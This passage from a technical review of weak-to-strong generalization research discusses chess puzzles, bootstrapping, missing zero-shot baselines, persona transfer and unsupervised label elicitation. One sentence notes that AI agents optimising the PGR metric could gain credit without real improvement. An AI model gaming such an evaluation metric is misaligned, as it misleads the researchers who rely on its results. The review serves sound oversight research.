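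Students trained for five epochs in batches of 32, or about 7,800 updates, with no early stopping. That gave them more chance to copy their supervisors' mistakes than on the language tasks, where training lasted at most two epochs.

The team scored only the first move of each solution. This is more lenient than Lichess's rule, which counts a puzzle as solved only if every move is right. But the team accepted only the listed move, even if another was just as good. This probably lowered the models' scores only slightly. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) tested image and video models on 10,000 puzzles and found that accepting equally good moves raised accuracy per move by at most 0.4 points.

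Burns and colleagues report no few-shot result for chess, and later work gives little basis for guessing one. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, described experiments in which three examples in the prompt greatly improved GPT-4o's chess. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results on 559 Lichess puzzles. Adding worked examples raised the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite solved from 26.3% to 32.4%, but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. These models also received an instruction, a description of the board and a list of legal moves. A base model continuing a game record already has the format, so examples could help mainly by showing that the next move should be the best one, not just a likely one.

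### Students that did worse than the untuned model

Zero-shot accuracy on the puzzles rose with model size. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student sometimes scored below the zero-shot accuracy of a model its own size, so training on the weak labels did harm. Burns and colleagues show this in a plot but don't say how many students it affected or how large the loss was.

The cause is probably the errors in the labels rather than fine-tuning itself. In a related experiment, the team fine-tuned the same kinds of models on correct labels for easy puzzles, and these models beat the zero-shot baseline on average.

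There is also direct evidence of copying. In all three settings, naively fine-tuned students agreed with their supervisors at a high rate, often noticeably above the supervisors' accuracy, so some of that agreement must have been on wrong answers. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, including on chess, but the difference was evidently not always large enough for them to keep the accuracy they had before training.

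### Why the untuned models were good at chess

Burns and colleagues call zero-shot prompting a strong baseline here, mainly because the pretraining data contained chess games. OpenAI had included only games by players with an Elo rating of at least 1800. (Elo ratings rise with wins and fall with losses, and 1800 is roughly the level of a good club player.)

Those records contain the moves people played, which were not always the best ones, while the solution to a puzzle is the best move. Pretraining therefore gave the models a lot of relevant training, but on a slightly different task, so fine-tuning on correct solutions could still improve them.

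Chess data in pretraining also makes a large difference in other models. ChessGPT-Base is a language model that, according to *UniMaia* (2026), was further pretrained on a mixture of text, game records and board positions. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) tested it on 300 checkmate puzzles, where it chose the right move in about 28% of positions, compared with about 1% for RedPajama 3B, a general base model.

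The zero-shot scores may understate what the untuned models could do. A model trained on human games learns to predict players of different strengths, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) cites evidence that such models estimate the players' strength from the moves. In *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, GPT-3.5 was markedly better at predicting the best move in games between players rated 1800 or higher than in games between players rated below 1400. If a puzzle comes from a badly played game, a base model may continue with another mediocre move. OpenAI's filter would have reduced this problem by removing weaker players from the pretraining games, but the prompts contained no hint that the player to move was strong. *UniMaia* tried one such hint with a later OpenAI model, placing a grandmaster game's header before the moves.

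The baseline is very different for models that cannot do the task before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) ran weak-to-strong experiments on Lichess puzzles with two families of open models, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. Under their test conditions, every untuned model scored 0.0%. After training on 1,000 correct solutions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model still scored under 2%, and it needed 10,000 to reach 28%. An unfamiliar answer format was therefore probably not the only cause, since a few hundred examples might have fixed that. When the baseline is zero, weak labels cannot do the kind of harm that the OpenAI team saw. Weak-to-strong results on chess therefore depend heavily on what the student learned in pretraining.

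In 2024 Willison suggested that only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for chess because of the company's filtered chess data. OpenAI has since lost that lead. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimated a rating of 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Naive weak fine-tuning on chess worked best when the two models were close in size, so the team also tried bootstrapping, which replaces one large step in size with several small ones. The smallest model labels puzzles to train a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest student.

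The OpenAI team used two intermediate models, so each chain had three rounds of weak-to-strong training. Every round used a new set of 50,000 puzzles. The final student trained on as many labels as under the naive method, but a better supervisor produced them.

Bootstrapping raised the PGR, especially for the larger students. As the gap between supervisor and student grew, accuracy levelled off with the naive method but kept rising with bootstrapping. Burns and colleagues also plotted the bootstrapped students against the zero-shot curve. They write that some students fell below that curve but don't specify whether any of these were bootstrapped, so it is unclear whether bootstrapping fully prevented the harm from weak labels or only reduced it.

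In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues conjecture that there was less to gain from small steps in these settings because a larger gap between supervisor and student did not lower the PGR.

The later experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues found a smaller benefit on chess as well. They started from a Qwen3 supervisor with 0.6 billion parameters and compared training each student directly on its labels with training through a chain:

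| Student | Direct, all labels eligible | Chain, all labels eligible | Direct, filtered labels | Chain, filtered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 30.1% | 35.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7% | 34.2% | 38.0% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 39.1% | 44.1% | 48.2% |

The filter is a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct. It helped every student more than the chain did. However, the researchers had to train it on puzzles with known solutions, which makes it less useful where nobody can check the answers. The OpenAI team had tried a simpler filter that kept only the labels the supervisor was most confident about. This simpler filter helped only when the labels were very inaccurate, on both chess and the language tasks.

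### Correct labels for easy puzzles

A weak supervisor will often be right on easy examples and wrong on hard ones. Burns and colleagues studied an idealised version of this, in which the labels are all correct but cover only easy puzzles. They call this problem easy-to-hard generalization.

Chess suits this test because every Lichess puzzle has an Elo rating. The site treats an attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle, so a puzzle that strong players fail gets a high rating. The researchers fine-tuned models on puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. They used 50,000 puzzles each time, except at the 800 cutoff, where only 25,000 were available.

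These models beat the zero-shot baseline on average across all the test puzzles, even when they had trained only on puzzles rated 800 or lower. They often improved on puzzles rated well above their training range, up to about 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, they only matched the zero-shot baseline or fell slightly below it.

Tens of thousands of correct answers to easy puzzles helped the model with easy and moderately hard ones, but on the hardest puzzles it did at least as well with no labels. Average accuracy alone would not show this difference. The result is discouraging for weak supervision, because a weak supervisor cannot label the hard examples.

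The ratings are an imperfect guide to difficulty for a model because they reflect what people find hard and apply to the whole solution, whereas the models had to find only the first move. A puzzle that begins with an obvious capture might have a high rating because its third move is difficult. Such errors would tend to blur the difference between easy and hard puzzles, though, so they are unlikely to explain why the advantage over zero-shot prompting disappeared.

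### The missing baseline for reward modelling

Burns and colleagues report neither zero-shot nor few-shot accuracy on the ChatGPT preference data, so it is unknown whether prompting would have matched fine-tuning there. The results from the language tasks and chess are not enough to determine this.

The fine-tuned models don't provide a substitute either. On the language tasks, a student was close to a zero-shot baseline before fine-tuning, but a reward model is not. It has a single output, which scores one reply at a time, and the team initialised that output with the weights of an arbitrary token. Before fine-tuning, the score therefore reflects how likely that token is to come next, which has no clear connection to the quality of the reply.

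A prompting baseline would have been easy to design. The researchers could have shown the model the conversation and both replies and asked which reply people would prefer. Later researchers did prompt open models on preference data.

It is hard to guess how well OpenAI's models would have done with prompting on reward modelling. On the language tasks, prompting worked well only for the largest models, and the paper's headline result for reward modelling uses a student at about the level of GPT-3.5, not GPT-4, which suggests a weak baseline. But the fine-tuned students improved little on their supervisor. The paper's accuracy scale for this setting runs from about 60% to 72%, so the gap between supervisor and ceiling was at most around 12 points, and recovering 10% of it adds about one point. A prompt only slightly more accurate than the weak supervisor would have matched that.

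### Fine-tuning on the conversations

The nearest evidence comes from an experiment with generative fine-tuning, or further training to predict text. The team first trained the strong model to predict the conversations in the preference data, ignoring which replies people had preferred and including even those ranked worst. They then trained it on the weak supervisor's preference labels.

The idea was to make the task more salient, meaning easier to draw out of what the model already represents, because base models may not naturally represent people's preferences between replies.

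Generative fine-tuning raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved models trained on the real preferences, so the team compared the students with a ceiling model given the same fine-tuning. The PGR also rose when the weak supervisors received this fine-tuning. When training was also stopped at the best point according to the correct answers, which a real supervisor could not do, the PGR reached about 30% to 40%.

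This result fits the view that the strong models had relevant knowledge the weak labels alone did not bring out. But the extra training may also have taught them something new about chat replies. Some of the replies may have come from humans or stronger models, which Burns and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of leakage.

Generative fine-tuning is not a prompting baseline, because it changes the model's weights and the final score still depends on the weak labels. To find out what those labels added, the team would have had to prompt the model before training it on them, ideally both with and without the generative fine-tuning.

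## Whether the student must also beat the untuned strong model

A student can beat its weak supervisor and still be less accurate than it was before training, as some of OpenAI's chess students were. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) argue in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization* that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student also beats the same strong model without weak supervision.

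A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI Superalignment Weak to Strong Generalization* similarly suggests that if five-shot prompting already achieves most of the PGR, the strong model may not need fine-tuning on the task.

### A floor that includes the untuned model

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 90%, while the untuned strong model scores 75% with a zero-shot prompt. The PGR is (70 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 33%, even though training lowered the strong model's score by five points. Using the untuned model as the student, without any weak labels, would have given a PGR of 50%.

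A stricter score could use the better of the weak supervisor and the untuned model as its floor. Somerstep and colleagues do not define such a score, so this one is only an illustration:

Stricter score = (student accuracy − floor) / (strong ceiling − floor)

In the example the floor is 75%, so the score is (70 − 75)/(90 − 75), or −33%. The student finished 5 points below the floor, a third of the 15 points that perfect training would have gained.

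The two scores differ only when the untuned model is better than the supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. The stricter score equals the PGR in this case because both use the teacher's 70% as the floor.

The stricter score depends on the prompt, so a careless prompt lowers the floor and makes training look better. Like the PGR, it is unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling, which could easily happen with the largest OpenAI models because they did well with prompting alone.

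### Teaching GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate

Somerstep and colleagues tested weak supervision on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI chat model. In their main experiment, they told two smaller chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Falcon-7B-Instruct, to answer 100 questions as a pirate would, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on those answers. They never told GPT-3.5-Turbo to be a pirate, so it had to learn the persona from the examples.

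The test questions came from 100-question versions of TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) and MMLU (exam questions). GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for content and, separately, for pirate style. Each cell below gives the content score, then the style score.

| Answers used to train GPT-3.5-Turbo | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
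| None (untuned) | 8.81 / 1.01 | 9.31 / 1.09 | 8.99 / 1.03 |
| Llama's | 6.77 / 9.50 | 8.60 / 9.34 | 7.62 / 1.05 |
| Falcon's | 4.41 / 7.83 | 4.93 / 7.28 | 5.49 / 6.97 |
| Llama's, refined in context | 8.74 / 9.40 | 9.15 / 7.09 | 8.97 / 1.03 |
| Falcon's, refined in context | 8.66 / 7.72 | 9.21 / 5.52 | 9.09 / 1.02 |

Naive weak fine-tuning lowered the content score in all six cases, and training on Falcon's answers lowered it much more than training on Llama's. One student trained on Falcon's answers replied, in pirate language, that porcupines attack by shooting their quills, which is a myth. GPT-4 gave the reply 3.15 for content and 8.25 for style.

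In most cases the student gained a persona but lost some accuracy, so whether it beat the untuned model depends on how much the persona matters relative to accuracy. The clearest failure is Llama on MMLU, where the student's content score fell by 1.37 points and its style score barely rose.

The content score measures accuracy only roughly, because GPT-4's instructions for it also mentioned depth, creativity and level of detail. A short, silly answer could therefore lose points without being wrong.

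The damage was smaller on another task, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo learned from Llama's answers how to explain science with analogies. Accuracy fell only from 9.93 to 9.42 out of 10, while the score for analogies rose from 0.30 to 9.28. The damage was larger when the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of women to which they had added factual errors. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy score fell from 8.97 to 7.80 and GPT-4o-mini's from 8.76 to 6.81. This is less direct evidence about weak supervision, because the errors did not come from a weaker model.

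Mathematics is a harder test for weak supervision, because a new style cannot make up for lost accuracy. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), training GPT-3.5-Turbo on the weak models' solutions made it worse at GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The 2024 paper acknowledges, however, that its theory does not cover passing on objective skills such as this.

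### Having the strong model refine the labels

The last two rows of the table show Somerstep and colleagues' proposed alternative. For each training question, they put a few other questions with weak answers into a prompt and have the strong model write a new answer. They then fine-tune the strong model on the new answers. They used five examples per prompt for the pirate task, three for GSM8K and two for MATH, a set of harder maths problems.

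Prompting a strong model with a weak model's answers should keep what those answers have in common and drop their individual mistakes. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered like a pirate and named John Wayne. GPT-3.5-Turbo, with other pirate answers in its prompt, also answered like a pirate but correctly named Paul Newman.

Refinement kept content close to the untuned model's level, but on MMLU the students did not learn the pirate style, probably because exam questions look so different from the training questions. In a second version, which worked better on MMLU, the strong model first summarised the style of the weak answers in one sentence, then followed that sentence as an instruction when writing new answers. Students trained this way scored 8.1 to 8.5 for content on MMLU and 7.5 to 8.1 for style.

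Somerstep and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for refinement. They treat the strong model as a mixture of two behaviours, such as an ordinary assistant and a pirate, and suppose that only the second is wanted. The weak labels are what a good pirate would answer, plus random noise. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards the labels, while a penalty holds it near its original behaviour. The error then depends on which force is stronger:

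- If the pull dominates, the error is at least about σ̃², the variance of the noise. The student copies the supervisor's mistakes.
- If the penalty dominates, the error is at least about w²δ², where w is the weight the strong model originally gave the unwanted behaviour and δ² is the average squared distance between the two behaviours' answers. The student stays much as it was.

With refinement, the upper bound on the error instead shrinks exponentially towards a small constant as the number of examples in the prompt grows. This requires the two behaviours to differ enough on those examples for the model to tell them apart.

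The formula behind the negative result makes a strong simplification by fitting the student to each noisy label separately, so errors on different questions cannot cancel out. A real student learns one set of weights from many labels, so random mistakes should partly average out. The 2025 follow-up cites other theoretical work in which weak training succeeds under different assumptions.

Somerstep and colleagues also prove that, in a more general version of their framework, both weak training and refinement leave an error that more data cannot remove. In a persona experiment with GPT-4o-mini, weak training lowered accuracy, while refinement preserved it but did not fully transfer the persona. A third method preserved accuracy and fully transferred the persona. The researchers sorted the strong model's own answers into clusters, chose the cluster closest to the weak answers, and fine-tuned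 the model on it. The weak labels in this method only select among things the strong model can already do, so it is close to pure elicitation.

For success to be non-trivial, the follow-up also requires a task that neither the weak data nor the untuned strong model is enough to solve alone. A language task on which GPT-4 scores near the ceiling with a one-line instruction would nearly fail this requirement, however well the student did.

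### Comparisons in the 2023 paper

Somerstep and colleagues also write that the 2023 paper did not compare its students with the strong model before weak supervision. This is wrong for chess, where the paper plots the students' results alongside a zero-shot curve.

It is also wrong for seven of the language tasks. The comparison is easy to miss because the zero-shot curve and the weak fine-tuning curves are in different panels of the same figure, and the text compares weak fine-tuning only with five-shot prompting.

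Burns and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning made models less accurate than zero-shot prompting on data unlike the training data.

The criticism does hold for reward modelling and for the other fifteen language tasks, which have no published score for the untuned model. Those fifteen make up most of the 22 tasks behind the median PGRs. Some students on these tasks could have a positive PGR and still do worse than the untuned model.

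### Base models and instruction-tuned models

The two groups probably reached different conclusions partly because they started with different kinds of strong model. Somerstep and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had already been trained to answer requests (instruction tuning). It scored around 9 out of 10 for content before being given any weak labels. They treat this model, without weak labels, as the "oracle" for accuracy, meaning the best result they expect. Their students therefore had almost no room to improve on content but could get much worse.

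OpenAI's students were base models, whose zero-shot accuracy was poor at most sizes. Weak labels could help these students just by showing what the task was and how to answer. Where the untuned strong model was worse than the weak supervisor, any student that beat its supervisor also beat the untuned model.

This reply is much less convincing for the largest base models. Zero-shot accuracy improved greatly with model size, so on some tasks naive fine-tuning on weak labels may have helped these models little or even hurt them. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss probably passes the stricter test on average, since it generally beat even five-shot prompting, but no published figure for individual tasks confirms this.

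It is also unclear whether base models are the right students for the problem OpenAI wanted to study. A developer with a superhuman model could first teach it to follow instructions on tasks that people can check, then tell it what to do on the others. In a discussion of Burns and colleagues' paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, one commenter called this "at least a strong baseline" and presumably better than training on preferences known to be bad. This assumes that instruction-following would carry over to tasks nobody can check, which neither group tested.

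The pirate experiment lacks this baseline too. The untuned GPT-3.5-Turbo scored about 1 for style because nobody asked it to be a pirate, whereas the weak models had explicit instructions. With the same instructions, it would probably have scored well on both style and content without fine-tuning. The good results from the one-sentence style summary support this. If so, the experiment greatly understates what the untuned model could do, though it still shows that bad labels can damage a good model.

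### The baseline in papers from 2025 and 2026

Some later papers report the untuned student's performance. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses 3-billion-parameter models to improve Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct, and measures its gains over the original models. It calls these "Base", although both are instruction-tuned. Its method improved on them substantially, so a weaker model can help even a student that already follows instructions.

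*Critique-GRPO* (2025) also reports a gain over the untuned student, averaging 12.3% for Qwen3-8B. The student learned from answers that a weaker model had corrected. But the weaker model received critiques containing the correct answers, which a real weak supervisor would not have. Most of the gain also seems to come from other parts of the training, since the student averaged 65.55% and a comparison method without the weaker model's corrections reached 63.75%.

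Other papers leave the baseline out. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give these accuracies for Qwen-14B as the student and GPT-2 as the supervisor, but none for Qwen-14B before training:

| Task | Weak supervisor | Naive weak fine-tuning | Selective method | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
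| CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the untuned model would match naive weak fine-tuning if it scored 66%. That doesn't seem hard for a model of this size.

The omission matters more for the selective method than for most, because this method trains the student on its own answers to questions that a classifier predicts it can answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from preserving what the untuned model could already do. Lang and colleagues could have checked this, since they prompted the strong model and graded its answers on other datasets to train the classifier.

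*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) also omits the untuned student's score from its text classification results, where the margins are narrower. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student, the supervisor scored 68.17%, the naive student 68.60% and the ceiling 72.15%. The paper's own method, which combines three weak models, reached 71.14%, a PGR of about 75%. If the untuned student had scored 70%, the naive method would have lowered its accuracy, and the new method's stricter score would be about 53%.

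Anthropic still used PGR as the target in its 2026 experiments, in which AI agents searched for better ways to train on weak labels. The accompanying paper by Wen, Qiu and colleagues reports a zero-shot baseline, so readers can make the comparison. But an agent trying to maximise PGR could get credit for restoring accuracy that a good prompt would have produced. Anthropic's technical post identifies evaluation design as the main bottleneck for this kind of automated research, and that design includes the choice of floor.

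## Later experiments with open models: prompts with weak, random and self-made labels

Since 2023, other researchers have repeated parts of OpenAI's comparison, mostly with open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. None used base models from the GPT-4 family, so they cannot check OpenAI's results directly. But they ran some controls that OpenAI's comparison lacked, such as prompts with random labels.

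### The closest replication

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared weak fine-tuning with five-shot prompting on SciQ, using OpenAI's instruction word for word. Their weak supervisor was a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, and their strong student was a Qwen base model with 7 billion. They did not fine-tune the supervisor on SciQ, so its labels, unlike OpenAI's weak labels, did not depend on the dataset's correct answers.

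Researchers fine-tuned the student on 5,000 weak labels or put five weak labels in its prompt. They then improved the labels by having the untuned 7-billion-parameter model write background knowledge, which they gave to the supervisor before it evaluated each answer.

| Weak labels | Weak supervisor | Weak fine-tuning | Five-shot prompt | Five-shot prompt with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.6% | 82.6% | 81.9% | 83.6% |
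| Improved | 74.9% | 84.8% | 82.1% | 84.3% |

With the original labels, the prompted student scored 0.7 points below the fine-tuned one and more than 14 points above its supervisor. Burns and colleagues did not report whether their prompted students beat their supervisors.

Showing the supervisor's confidence next to each label added 1.7 points. However, the prompt also included a warning that some of the example answers might be wrong, which may account for part of the gain. Sang and colleagues describe the confidence as belonging to the weak labels, but one sentence attributes it to the strong student, so it is not entirely clear whose confidence the prompt contained.

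Better labels improved fine-tuning by 2.2 points and the plain prompt by only 0.2. The prompt's small gain makes sense because the average number of wrong labels in a five-shot prompt fell only from 1.6 to 1.3. Choosing examples similar to the test question helped the prompt more, raising its score from 81.9% to 82.7%.

Most of these differences are too small to rely on. If the test set had 2,000 items, as in the paper's earlier experiments, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The results also come from only one dataset and one pair of models.

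Sang and colleagues give no strong ceiling for these models, so the PGR cannot be calculated, and no zero-shot score to show what the five labels added. Lang and colleagues measured a SciQ ceiling of 93.4% for a Qwen model twice the size. If the ceiling here were 90%, the PGR would be 67% for weak fine-tuning and 64% for the plain prompt.

The supervisor was also weak partly because it had not been trained on the task. In Lang and colleagues' experiments, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on correct SciQ labels reached 83.8% accuracy, slightly higher than the 7-billion-parameter student reached with either method using the original weak labels.

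Prompting did surprisingly well with such a small student. EleutherAI assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's size. By that estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model in OpenAI's series would have used about 1/80,000 of GPT-4's compute, and prompting worked poorly at that scale in OpenAI's experiments. Newer open models train on much more text for their size, which may explain part of the difference. The rest may be due to SciQ, which tests recall and has a clear instruction.

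### Weaker prompting results on commonsense tasks

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* found a much larger gap with a student of similar size. Its main comparison of methods used Llama 3 8B as the student and a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model as the supervisor. The tasks were HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can tell how a short passage continues, and two of OpenAI's seven prompted tasks, CosmosQA and Social IQa.

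The researchers set an imaginary price of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a weak one, then looked for the most accurate mixture at each budget:

| Budget | Share of weak labels in the best fine-tuning mixture | Few-shot prompt, weak labels | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with two examples in each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 58% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 58% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 58% | 77% | 77% |
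| $1,025 | 30% | 58% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 58% | 87% | 88% |

The $65 row is the most useful comparison with OpenAI's work, because fine-tuning and prompting both use only weak labels there. Fine-tuning on at most 650 of those labels beat the prompt by 12 points. Prompting was the best method only at budgets too small for fine-tuning. OpenAI found the same for its smaller students, so the near-tie on SciQ probably depends on the task.

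Combining the two methods helped most at $65. The number and quality of the examples in the prompt made little difference, but the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning mattered a lot. This suggests that the examples mainly showed the model what the task was.

OpenAI's fine-tuned students may have lacked that help, since their inputs probably contained no instruction. If every input had included a short prompt, naive fine-tuning on weak labels might have done better, and prompting might have matched it only at a larger model size or not at all.

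Larger models also needed fewer labels. On MMLU, 256 or 1,024 correct labels elicited most of Llama 3 70B's ability, but did not reliably do the same for the 8B model. This fits OpenAI's finding that a few examples were enough only for the largest students. In the same test, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, but OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions, so it is not a substitute for the GPT-4 base model.

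### Replications that leave out the prompt

EleutherAI's 2024 replication covered the same language datasets as OpenAI's paper but reported no prompting baseline. EleutherAI found weak-to-strong generalization on all 21 datasets with informative results. On four others, including three from ETHICS, the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly.

EleutherAI also found only weak evidence that the confidence loss helps at this scale. The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. In OpenAI's experiments, the confidence loss generally kept fine-tuning ahead of prompting for the largest students. A replication with an 8-billion-parameter student could easily miss that advantage, even if it included a prompting baseline.

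*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) comes closer to including a baseline, because it reports the student's accuracy before weak-to-strong training. Its researchers used EleutherAI's code on 15 of the language tasks, with 12 pairs of models. Average accuracy was 75.1% for the student before training, 79.2% for its supervisor, 82.5% for the student after training on weak labels, and 86.3% for the ceiling.

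The starting score comes from a classifier trained on top of the student, so it does not measure how accurate the student could have been with a prompt. The researchers also dropped three weaker supervisors after finding that training on their labels lowered the student's accuracy on some tasks. An untuned baseline matters most in those cases, so omitting them probably makes weak supervision look somewhat safer in the reported average than it is.

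In the same experiments, fine-tuning on thousands of weak labels seems to pass on some of the supervisor's own knowledge, which a five-shot prompt probably can't do to much extent. The student trained on weak labels correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. Random variation between training runs would explain only about 10 to 12 percentage points of this.

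*EnsemW2S* (2025), which combines several weak models into one supervisor, reports the pretrained student's performance alongside that of students trained on weak labels. Like the zero-shot prompt in Anthropic's 2026 study, this baseline helps show whether training improved on the untuned model. It does not repeat OpenAI's comparison between prompting with weak labels and fine-tuning on them.

### What examples contribute when their labels are wrong

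Prompts with random labels show how much examples help when their labels carry no information.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried such prompts on Llama 3.1 base models. Their main tasks were judging solutions to GSM8K maths problems, judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, and choosing the better of two replies to a user (Alpaca). They used the 8B model for GSM8K and the 70B model for the other two.

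In one experiment, the prompt contained two examples, one labelled "True" and the other "False" at random. This recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between zero-shot prompting and many-shot prompting with correct labels, which can use a hundred or more examples. The measure resembles PGR, but its floor is the untuned strong model's performance instead of a weak supervisor's.

On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought accuracy within one point of few-shot prompting with correct labels. Apparently, the model could already identify which replies people prefer and mostly needed the example to show it the task.

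On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels stopped improving at about 61%, with four examples. With correct labels, it kept rising, to about 68% with 16 examples. Judging mathematics may depend more on the labels than the other tasks do. However, GSM8K was also the only task run with the 8B model, so the difference could be due to model size.

On a fourth task, choosing which of two blog posts a man wrote, random labels pushed accuracy well below the zero-shot score of about 75%. Many correct labels raised accuracy only to about 78%. OpenAI's largest students may also have had little to gain from labeled examples on some tasks, which is another reason to compare their zero-shot and weak-label prompts directly.

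The number of possible answers also matters. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (Liu, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested prompts on 17 classification tasks with two to five classes, one with 28 and one with 77. The table gives the average macro F1 of Llama 3 8B, in percent, with 4, 8 and 16 examples. In the last row, the model made its own labels, starting from random ones.

| Labels in the prompt | Ordinary tasks | Tasks with many classes |
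|---|---|---|
| No examples | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| Random | 42.7 / 50.3 / 43.8 | 4.5 / 3.7 / 2.5 |
| Correct | 53.3 / 56.6 / 61.1 | 21.0 / 26.5 / 29.1 |
| Self-made | 57.5 / 63.2 / 61.4 | 24.6 / 27.2 / 33.4 |

On the ordinary tasks, prompting with eight randomly labeled examples recovered about 60% of the performance gap between using no examples and using correctly labeled ones. Using four or 16 randomly labeled examples recovered only about 15%. On the tasks with many classes, randomly labeled examples gave much worse results than no examples.

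A random label is right half the time on a yes/no task but only 1 time in 28 on a task with 28 classes. OpenAI's language tasks were all yes/no, so five random labels would include 2.5 correct ones on average, compared with 3.5 from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time.

Much of the benefit of OpenAI's weak-label prompts could therefore have come from showing the model the task and answer format. The labels still mattered somewhat, because OpenAI's prompts did better with ground-truth labels than with weak ones. Prompting GPT-4 with random labels would have shown how much the weak labels themselves contributed.

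### Fine-tuning with 2,000 or 30,000 examples

Shrivastava and colleagues also fine-tuned models on labels produced without outside supervision. With about 2,000 training examples, their best simple method closed 91% to 99% of the performance gap between the untuned model and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

On GSM8K and Alpaca, the unsupervised methods no longer nearly matched fine-tuning on correct labels when given about 30,000 examples. Fine-tuning on correct labels improved by roughly 10 points. The unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

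The likely reason is that a small training set mainly elicits knowledge the model already has, while a large one can also add new knowledge. A model's own labels contain only what it can already infer, so adding more of them provides no new knowledge. Repeatedly training a model on its latest answers can also reinforce its mistakes.

Prompts have a similar limit. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, the few-shot prompt stayed at 58% however large the labelling budget was.

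The size of OpenAI's datasets therefore affects how to interpret its comparison. The half of SciQ used to train the student probably had about 11,700 items, which falls between Shrivastava and colleagues' two settings. With a larger dataset, the strong ceiling could reflect more knowledge learned in training, so even a prompt that drew out everything the model already knew would fall short of it. Where prompting nearly matched the ceiling for OpenAI's largest models, thousands of correct labels had evidently taught them little they could not already do.

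### Letting the strong model make its own labels

The strong model can also write its own labels. Somerstep and colleagues' refinement method, in which it rewrites the weak answers, gets partway there.

The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, internal coherence maximization (ICM), replaces outside labels entirely. It searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the strong base model. It gives each set D of labelled examples a score:

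U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from the others. For each example, the researchers put all the other labelled examples in the prompt and take the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that example's label. P(D) is the sum of these logarithms. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both marked correct. The number α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

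The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely, with the examples labelled so far in the prompt.
3. Fix any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the new label if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only some of the time, and less often as the search continues.

The random start is needed because, without any examples, the model did little better than guessing. This agrees with the random-label results.

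The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on about 2,500 examples with different labels:

| Source of the labels | GSM8K (8B model) | TruthfulQA (70B model) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.1% | 92.0% |
| The model itself, using ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% |

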